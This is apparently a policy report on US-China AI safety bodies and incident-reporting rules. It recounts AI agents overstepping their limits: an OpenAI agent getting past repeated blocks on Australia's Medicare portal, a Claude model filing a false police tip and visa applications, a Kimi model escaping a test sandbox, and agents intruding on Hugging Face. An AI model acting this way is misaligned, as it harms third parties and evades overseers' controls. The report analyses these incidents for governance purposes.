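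In February 2025, DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website was only in English and had many broken links. The site described CnAISDA as representing China in dialogue with foreign research institutions. It listed ten experts, without giving their roles, but no director. The site was still online on April 1, 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with extreme AI risks, consulted its "About Us" page for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

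Private donors are unlikely to fill the funding gap. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, partly because the rules on philanthropy make it hard to fund independent organizations. The government or CnAISDA's member institutions will almost certainly have to pay for any staff who can answer a call at night.

As of November 2026, the public record of CnAISDA's activity is thin, though CnAISDA may have done more in closed meetings, which leave few traces. In Paris it circulated a six-point proposal, which included a call for research institutions, companies and governments to share more information about safety standards, regulation and technical research. The proposal does not mention incident reports. The English text proposes early warning "thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the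 Chinese text proposes early warnings about such systems. Warnings would be much closer to the purpose of an incident channel, but the proposal does not specify who would issue or receive them.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted several panels with foreign experts on subjects including risks from AI agents and technical ways of verifying agreements. Companies also renewed the 2024 safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, had signed the original commitments but did not renew them, and CnAISDA evidently could not make it do so.

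More than 70 people attended its most recent known event, on July 18, 2026. They included members of delegations from the United States, Britain and several other countries, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation and named loss of control over long tasks as one of three main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an organization's AI safety practices are. The guests also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have.

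The event took place after Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion but before OpenAI did, when almost nobody knew whose agents were responsible. Chinese evaluators, American visitors and foreign embassy staff attended. The institute's account of the event, published on July 22, does not mention the intrusion. A commentary on the website of Fu's Center for International Security and Strategy later cited the intrusion as a reason the two countries needed to keep talking.

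The institute ends its account by promising that CnAISDA will advance research on frontier AI evaluation, promote safety standards and continue to represent China abroad. That goes somewhat beyond Carnegie's 2025 findings. But the research presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and there is still no sign that CnAISDA has its own testing team.

Other Chinese groups can also talk to American developers directly. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group that is not on CnAISDA's member list, briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Concordia has worked closely with the Shanghai laboratory, including on its framework for managing frontier risks, so Concordia's separation from CnAISDA is partly a formality.

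### Does China have a counterpart institute?

Fu and Xue both presented CnAISDA as China's AI safety institute, and outside specialists have accepted that description. Before CnAISDA existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of possible Chinese equivalents. In August 2025 the think tank added a note to the survey calling CnAISDA the official counterpart. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, has also publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA.

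Lee and Hedlin disagree, writing in October 2026 that China still had no equivalent of CAISSI, meaning a specialized, central AI safety body with a specific mandate. The government has broad power over technology companies, but CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology and other agencies share the oversight. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian text that closely follows theirs, adds that many of the most capable experts work at research institutes that cannot compel companies to open their best models or internal logs. To discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, the government sent CAC and NDRC representatives to the laboratories.

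Part of the disagreement is about what "counterpart" means. The label fits CnAISDA if it means a body that a foreign institute can write to when it wants a Chinese partner for a meeting, and where somebody can speak for China's research community. It fits much less well if a counterpart has to do the same work. Neither body can compel companies, but the US center has its own budget and tasks and tests models itself, while CnAISDA has members that test models under their own names. For incident work, Lee and Hedlin have the better argument, because somebody has to examine the evidence and take responsibility for the result.

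Neither government has an institution that combines the skills to evaluate models with authority over national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). A Chinese copy of the US center would therefore not fill this gap. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expects that either the NDRC or the foreign ministry's arms control department would lead a Chinese delegation. He would match other subjects to other ministries, such as MIIT for industry standards. CnAISDA's experts could advise the lead agency but not replace it.

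Under China's existing rules, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model, according to China technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A CnAISDA member called in after an incident involving an unreleased model might therefore have no prior knowledge of it.

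CnAISDA could still get a stronger mandate. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines in October 2026 that called for similar systems and left agencies to write the standards and decide what companies must do. Those agencies could give some of the technical work to CnAISDA's members, or they could build the systems in their own departments and leave CnAISDA to hold meetings.

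### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded a much more prominent international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Governments signed the agreement creating it on July 16, 2026, two days before CnAISDA's evening event in the same city, as China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) announced. WAICO is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

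WAICO could replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for international work on AI, because it has much higher political standing. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement for China. The next day Xi presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, a report from Kenya's national broadcaster, KBC. No Chinese leader of that rank is known to have launched or promoted CnAISDA. Chinese diplomats with limited time for AI may well spend most of it on the organization Xi has endorsed.

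But WAICO and CnAISDA deal with different groups. WAICO is an organization of governments, and AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* points out that no major Western democracy has joined. Its members are mostly interested in development, including access to computing power and the use of AI in health care and farming. CnAISDA was designed to talk with AI safety institutes, most of which belong to countries outside WAICO. Two days after the signing, it was still presenting itself as China's representative to those institutes.

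WAICO may therefore replace CnAISDA as the main symbol of China's AI diplomacy without taking over its contacts. It offers little for incidents involving the United States, which is not a member. It could become useful if a Chinese AI agent caused harm in a country such as Indonesia, but its stated aims of making AI beneficial, safe and fair are too general to show whether it will handle such cases.

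### Which members could handle incident data

Accounts of CnAISDA do not describe any member as responsible for receiving incident reports. The table lists what each member might contribute, based on its known work and the authority that oversees it.

| Member | Authority above it | Possible contribution after an incident | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Gather companies' accounts and test the model | Would need the ministry's backing to get evidence from an unwilling company |
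| CCID | MIIT | Coordinate the institutions involved | Does work for the military industry, which would worry Americans |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed; its exact reporting line is unclear | Rerun the model and look for the cause | Needs the developer's logs and, for an unreleased model, access |
| BAAI | Government-backed; its exact reporting line is unclear | Rerun the model and look for the cause | On a US trade blacklist since March 2025 |
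| Institute of Automation | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Study causes and remedies | No known role in collecting evidence from companies |
| Tsinghua University | State supervision, as a public university | Advise officials and host exchanges of lessons | Cannot speak for the state or compel a company |
| Peking University | State supervision, as a public university | Provide experts | No specific role in CnAISDA's known work |
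| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State supervision; no ministry identified | Help organize exchanges | No known role in collecting evidence from companies |

CAICT looks like the best candidate to receive confidential company data. It already knows the main developers, and MIIT could ask it to examine a report without creating a new body. Because CAICT sits under a ministry, its findings would also carry more weight in Beijing than a university's, but an American recipient might trust a university more for the same reason.

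A recent case with a Chinese model shows how the work might be divided. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, bypassed a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, researchers told Reuters. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried the report under the title *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If no harm followed, this was a near miss, and a foreign institute learned of it first. The British could send their findings to CnAISDA, and the Shanghai laboratory could try to reproduce them with the same evaluation software. Neither could make Moonshot change the model, and Beijing would need a regulator to do that.

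Reporting of live incidents also bypasses the network. Under national guidelines, companies are to report serious generative AI incidents to the authorities, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. CnAISDA's founding members do not include CAC, the security services or China's national computer emergency response team, which has helped explain official AI safety policy. CnAISDA's experts would therefore see a report only if one of those bodies or the company chose to share it with them.

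## How incident reports reach the two governments

A government can warn another government only about incidents it knows of, and it usually learns of them from others. In several cases that became public in 2026, the source was the company whose AI agent had misbehaved, which disclosed the incident days or weeks after discovering it. Under US law, the timing was largely up to the company. China has had much stricter reporting deadlines since November 2025, but they apply mainly to the operator of the damaged network, who may not know that an AI agent was involved.

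### Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, failed, and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Albanese later said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent but that it had found a way around.

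Published accounts date the breach to either June 18 or June 19, and both dates are correct. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, places it between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented the case by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, Australian time, 83 days after the breach. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

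OpenAI explained in its email that its model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company had found no sign that the model had seen patient records or credentials. But OpenAI described this as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily sweep of the inbox the following afternoon.

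The agency then handled the tip as it would any other. Its staff spent several days checking whether the weakness was real, confirmed it on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. About half an hour before taking it offline, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard on September 19, nine days after the email arrived.

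Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard on September 19. A ministerial aide had texted the agency's head of information security to ask whether anybody had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". He answered that nobody had, because staff had first worked on verifying the breach, limiting it and looking for further traces. That order was sensible, since a vulnerability in a government server needs fixing before anybody studies the agent that found it. But the delay is probably the best available evidence that when no procedure names such a body as a recipient, it learns of an incident only when somebody remembers to tell it.

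The case also shows how much technical and political severity can differ. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and told the minister in a briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications. Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable", and the government set up a taskforce. If a Chinese agency had received the same email, a purely technical severity threshold might have kept the matter out of the incident channel until a politician found out.

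On September 9, hours before the email, OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but said it was preparing one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By September 18, an Australian official was quoting press reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The official did not know whether the Medicare breach fell into either group. The schedule covers publication, not warnings to victims, and OpenAI itself decides when a case is ready.

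### Anthropic's police tip and visa applications

Anthropic had similar delays with incidents in the United States. One of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page. The police department's spam filter caught the message, and investigators never received it.

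Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company conceded in its report that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions," as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

Accounts differ by a day on when Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police. The police said that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, notified the department on October 7 and met its officials the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile article reposted from the blog ZeroHedge, cites a footnote in Anthropic's report that says the company shared its finding on October 8, after completing a technical review. Both dates could be right if Anthropic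 sent a short notice first and gave the details at the meeting. October 7 is the better date for the notice because the police received it and list the two contacts separately.

A State Department official said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the department's website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the department on October 8. The department had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. Anthropic published a report on October 9 but did not name the agencies or other outside organizations involved, because some of them had asked it not to.

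Freedom Bunker describes one way such submissions may come about. According to its paraphrase of the report, an unreleased research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the live site and submitted the real form. The article does not identify the form, so it is unclear whether this is the visa case.

| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | First notice to the affected body | From event to notice |
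|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10, Australian time | 83 days |
| Claude model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 81 days |
| Claude model submits one US visa application | May | Late September | October 8 | At least 130 days |
| Claude model submits 19 more | August | Late September | October 8 | 38 to 68 days |

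The late September discovery date for the visa applications comes from the White House, which gave that date for the incidents Anthropic disclosed that week.

Most of the delay came before the companies knew about the incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to report it. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident or reasonably believes that one has happened, so they can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by six days and the Australian one by nearly four weeks, a long time for a government trying to work out who has been in its servers. Finding incidents sooner depends on how closely companies watch their agents while they are running.

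### The Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic's report prompted the first federal demand aimed at AI developers in general. President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the administration's AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Anthropic contacted the Force on October 9, a day after telling the State Department. Later that day the Force declared that companies had a national security obligation to disclose and remedy such incidents and could not treat this as voluntary.

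Aydogan wrote that the statement did not specify how the government would enforce this or what penalty a company would face. It is also unclear whom companies must tell. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, administration officials said they were requiring companies to notify "affected parties" and fix the problem. That would cover the Philadelphia police and the State Department. If the officials also meant foreign victims, it would cover a Chinese ministry, and a company could then satisfy the demand by writing to Beijing without informing Washington.

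A White House statement is a weak basis for a legal duty, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. Large developers would still be unwise to ignore it, because they depend heavily on the government's goodwill. Even the task force seemed to regard the question of a legal duty as open. Eight days later, its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). Clayton said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for it. He wanted a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate a response.

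The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. Emil Michael, a vice chairman of the Force and the senior technology official at the Defense Department, is in charge of building the reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often harms nobody, so Michael's list would include some near misses and vulnerabilities as well as incidents.

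The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. That period ends on February 1, 2027, if counted from the Force's creation. Stan counts from the meeting that adopted the charter, which would make the deadline February 12. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, but they agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

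On November 12 the Force met again. CNA reported that Michael spoke about progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. In describing the meeting, the spokesperson did not specify what would trigger a developer's report, when it would be due or who would receive it. Until the Force settles those three points, a company with a runaway agent has a general instruction to tell the victim but no published reporting form.

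Incident reports sent to the Super Intelligence Force may also reach the Justice Department, which has set up its own task force to organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. That task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its founding memorandum of October 13 makes it the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Companies that report incidents will want to know whether their reports could be shared with it.

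The US center, CAISI, has no publicly assigned role in this. Its technical staff could read a developer's logs for Michael, and the plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House would bring those officials closer to the Force. But Michael works at the Defense Department, and the center is part of the Commerce Department. If he builds the system around his own department, the center may see only the cases someone forwards to it.

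### Voluntary reports to the US center

The only direct route to CAISSI is through the practices that NIST, CISA and NSA issued in October. The agencies ask developers to report incidents voluntarily to CAISSI and NSA, and to give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

This route would probably have covered all of the cases in the table. The Medicare breach is the easiest to classify because the agent got past explicit blocks. The false tip is harder because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms. But the definition of a control incident includes actions that compromise "implicit" policies, and according to National Law Review, the agencies' examples include unauthorized communications with outside parties. An operator should not need a written rule against its model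 giving false evidence to the police. The visa applications could qualify for the same reason, though a company could still argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant" and decide not to report them.

The practices don't set a deadline in hours, so even a very good report could reach the center very late. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to look further at what AI incident reports should contain, including technical evidence and the context of an incident. That work could improve the reports without requiring any company to send one.

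### California and New York

The only American statutes written for incidents at frontier AI developers are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover the largest systems. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must give the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

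SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

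None of the cases in the table clearly meets any of these. Nobody was hurt, and the agents mostly deceived or bypassed outsiders. Even the Hugging Face intrusion could qualify only as deception of the developer, and that is doubtful. OpenAI's agents did use an unsanctioned message board, but during a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to provoke such behavior. California's law is aimed at disasters and signs that one is approaching, so most events that could cause a misunderstanding between two governments fall below its threshold.

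A large developer, which the law defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. That is a modest sum for a company of this size, so the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation may give it a stronger reason to report than the fine does.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it after the governor signed it, and its definitions now largely follow California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred, which is much less time than California allows. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

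Neither law makes the US center a recipient. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, which could then share it with the center, but the office does not have to. Officials in Washington could therefore be trying to answer a question from Beijing without a report that California already has. The office may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state duty if the federal rule is at least as strict. Writing such a rule would give the Force a practical way to bring the two systems together.

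Relations between the federal government and the states are not good enough to take cooperation for granted. The Justice Department's new task force takes over the work of an earlier group, which the attorney general announced in January 2026 after an executive order called for it to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration now wants early warning of incidents, but it has inherited a legal team formed to challenge the kind of state law that requires such warning.

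### The pending CISA rule

A broader federal duty to report incidents is close to taking effect, though Congress did not design it for AI. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to make companies in critical sectors report serious cyber incidents. According to MeriTalk (2026), CISA missed its September target and sent its final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the rule was still under review on November 11. The final text and effective date are not public. The National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect early in 2027.

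As proposed, the rule would cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, energy, finance and health care. A covered company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours. It would also have to report new facts as they emerged until it had resolved the incident. An incident counts if it jeopardizes an information system or its information without lawful authority and has substantial consequences, such as a large loss of data or availability, a serious effect on safety, a major disruption of operations or a significant compromise through a third party.

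The company that experiences the incident must report it. If the rule had been in force in July and Hugging Face had been large enough to be covered, it would probably have had to report within three days of cutting off the intruder. It could have described the stolen credentials but not whose agents had taken them. OpenAI might have had to report that the agents had taken over one of its own clusters, if it judged the damage substantial. The rule as described would not clearly have required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into somebody else's system, which Hugging Face needed to know.

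CISA could still make the connection by comparing reports. On November 9 it introduced a more detailed version of its voluntary reporting form, with questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of intruders' techniques. CISA expects the common terms to help it recognize related incidents. If agents from one laboratory used the same unusual method against a bank and a hospital, CISA might trace both reports to one source. It would make the connection much faster with the AI developer's own account of what its agents did.

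The 2022 act relies on demands for information and subpoenas, which a court can enforce, and sets no fixed fine for a missed deadline. The US center has no part in this route either. The rule would let a company report to another federal agency instead of CISA if that agency has its own reporting requirement and an agreement with CISA. The center has no reporting requirement, so it could not become such an agency without new powers. It could only ask CISA for reports that seemed to involve an AI agent.

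Federal civilian agencies must already report cyber incidents. Anthropic's visa applications would fit even that requirement poorly, because the test model used a public form in the ordinary way and did not compromise any State Department system.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered AI incident reporting for several years without requiring it. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST, the US center's parent agency, add AI vulnerabilities to its national database of software flaws and look into a voluntary way of tracking AI incidents. A Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, proposed a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents. Both lapsed when that Congress ended. Either bill would have given NIST a defined role in collecting information, but neither would have required developers to supply any.

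The July intrusion has not changed this approach much. In November 2026 House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity, ExecutiveGov reported. The most relevant, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board in CISA. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It could not regulate, and nobody could face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

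Such a board could help with lesson sharing with other countries, since an independent account of causes is easier to pass abroad than a company's own logs. It would do little for urgent notification, because its members would have to vote before opening an investigation. Another of the bills, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help federal agencies see which AI agents run on their networks and shut them off if necessary. That covers agents an agency has installed, but not an outside agent that submits visa applications through a public form. None of the four bills, as ExecutiveGov describes them, would require developers to report incidents.

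### China's incident reporting measures

China already has a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents, with very short deadlines. CAC's Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since November 1, 2025, apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. They cover incidents caused by attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware faults, human error or natural disasters that damage networks, systems or data and affect the state, society or the economy. This definition is broad enough to include such damage by an AI agent, whether or not anyone intended it.

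The measures divide incidents into four grades: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. Operators must report incidents in the top three. An incident is at least relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The thresholds for a particularly major incident are 100 million people and 100 million yuan.

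The deadline depends on who runs the network. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell the regulator for its sector and the police. If the incident is major or worse, the regulator has another half hour to inform CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own department's cybersecurity office. All other operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of CAC, which must report major incidents to the national office within an hour.

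Under the published deadlines, news of a grave incident at a Chinese power company can reach the national authorities 90 minutes after the reporting period begins. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an Australian inbox to the prime minister's office, even after the company had decided to send it. The published deadlines do not show how often Chinese operators meet them, and an operator cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, however long the deadline.

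A first report has to cover what happened, how serious it is, what the operator has done about it, the preliminary cause and any clues about an attacker. If the operator cannot establish the cause in time, it may report the basic facts first and add the rest later. The operator then submits a summary within 30 days of the end of the response. This two-stage process would suit an incident channel well, because the first report could support an urgent notification to Washington and the summary could later supply some of the lessons.

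People who do not know which office to call can report incidents to CAC through its national hotline, 12387, online or by email. Operators must require the companies that maintain their systems to tell them about incidents and help with reporting. An AI developer that supplies a service to a Chinese hospital could therefore have a contractual duty to warn the hospital about incidents.

China's rules, however, have much the same gap as the American rule. They are triggered by damage to a network operated in China. If a Beijing laboratory found that its agent had broken into an American university's servers, the measures would not clearly require it to report the incident. The laboratory's own systems may be working perfectly, and the thresholds for lost data and money seem to refer to harm within China. The laboratory might report anyway, since few Chinese companies would want CAC to learn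 of such an incident from the Americans.

A breach like the Medicare one might not have to be reported even if the victim were Chinese. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Services Australia thought the impact was low. A Chinese agency that reached the same view could grade a similar breach as "general", which the measures would not require it to report. China's system is designed to get reports of large losses to Beijing quickly. A small intrusion by a foreign country's AI agent could seriously damage diplomatic relations and still fall below the reporting threshold.

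Penalties come from other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature amended in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. Fines for failing to meet security duties now rise with the damage, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for especially grave consequences, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. Under the reporting measures, an operator faces heavier punishment if late, missing or false reporting leads to serious harm. An operator that had reasonable protections in place and reported promptly may receive a lighter penalty or none. This gives operators an incentive to report, one that American developers do not yet have at the federal level.

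The amended law also includes its first article on AI, which commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives the ministries a basis for further regulation but does not create a separate duty to report AI incidents.

### Duties of generative AI providers

China's rules for generative AI deal mostly with content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report that too. The Measures don't define "promptly" in hours.

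The second duty could matter in an international case. If a provider noticed that a criminal in China was using its public chatbot to plan an attack on an American hospital, it would have to tell the Chinese authorities, who could then pass the information to the US government. The provider need not wait for the attack to succeed, so the report might come in time to prevent harm.

The interim measures may not cover agents that escape from a laboratory, because they exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the table above happened during internal work or tests. A Chinese company that had a similar accident could argue that the interim measures did not apply to the model, and it might well be right. The general incident measures would then be the only binding rule, and they have the gap for foreign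 victims described above.

MIIT also collects reports of vulnerabilities in network products, but a company can report a flaw without revealing that an agent has already used it to attack someone.

### The Governance Framework and CnAISDA

China's most detailed official treatment of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document now in version 3.0. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version in September 2024. That version called for emergency plans and drills, and for a mechanism for developers, service providers and specialist institutes to share information about AI risks and threats. The second version, published a year later, gave more attention to the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

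The framework still matters because Chinese regulators often turn ideas from guidance into standards and binding rules. The national guidelines that tell companies to report serious generative AI incidents are also soft law, though a Chinese company may find it hard to justify ignoring them to an official. The agencies due to write standards under the party and State Council's October guidelines could also make parts of the framework binding. They could close the gap for escaped agents by requiring developers to report any unauthorized action by their systems, no matter who is harmed.

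These reports go to CAC and its provincial branches, the police or the sector's regulator, but not to CnAISDA. The national computer emergency response team, which helps run the reporting system, is not a founding member of CnAISDA. The closest connection is through MIIT, which regulates telecommunications. A report of a serious incident at a telephone company would reach the ministry within an hour, and the ministry could ask CAICT, its own think tank and a CnAISDA member, to examine the technical evidence. CAICT would be doing that work for the ministry, so the other CnAISDA members might never hear of the case.

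As the Australian case suggests, CnAISDA and the US center can count on receiving reports only if somebody writes their names into the procedure.

The table sets the main duties side by side.

| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Super Intelligence Force statement, October 2026 | Security incident involving a company's model | None published | Affected parties; a duty to tell the Force itself is unclear | None stated |
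| US: NIST, CISA and NSA practices, October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | None | CAISSI and NSA | None; voluntary |
| US: California, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| US: New York, from January 2027 | Incident defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
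| US: CISA rule, as proposed | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | Subpoena and court enforcement |
| China: incident measures, critical infrastructure | Incident graded relatively major or worse | 1 hour | Sector regulator and police | Under the Cybersecurity Law, up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| China: incident measures, central government bodies | Same | 2 hours | The department's own cybersecurity office | Under the applicable laws |
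| China: incident measures, other operators | Same | 4 hours | Provincial branch of CAC | Under the Cybersecurity Law, up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| China: generative AI measures | Illegal content or illegal use of a public service | "Promptly" | The relevant authorities | Under other laws; otherwise warnings, orders to correct or suspension of the service |
| China: Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance on AI risks | No binding deadline | No binding recipient | None |

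## The incident channel agreed by Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to create a channel for sending each other reports of AI incidents, but each published only about a sentence on it. Most of what outsiders know about how it might work comes from officials' remarks and from the talks that led to the agreement.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans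 should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration returned to the subject at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He considered such talks safe because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to launch talks between their governments. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation, though the dates, participants and agenda had not been settled.

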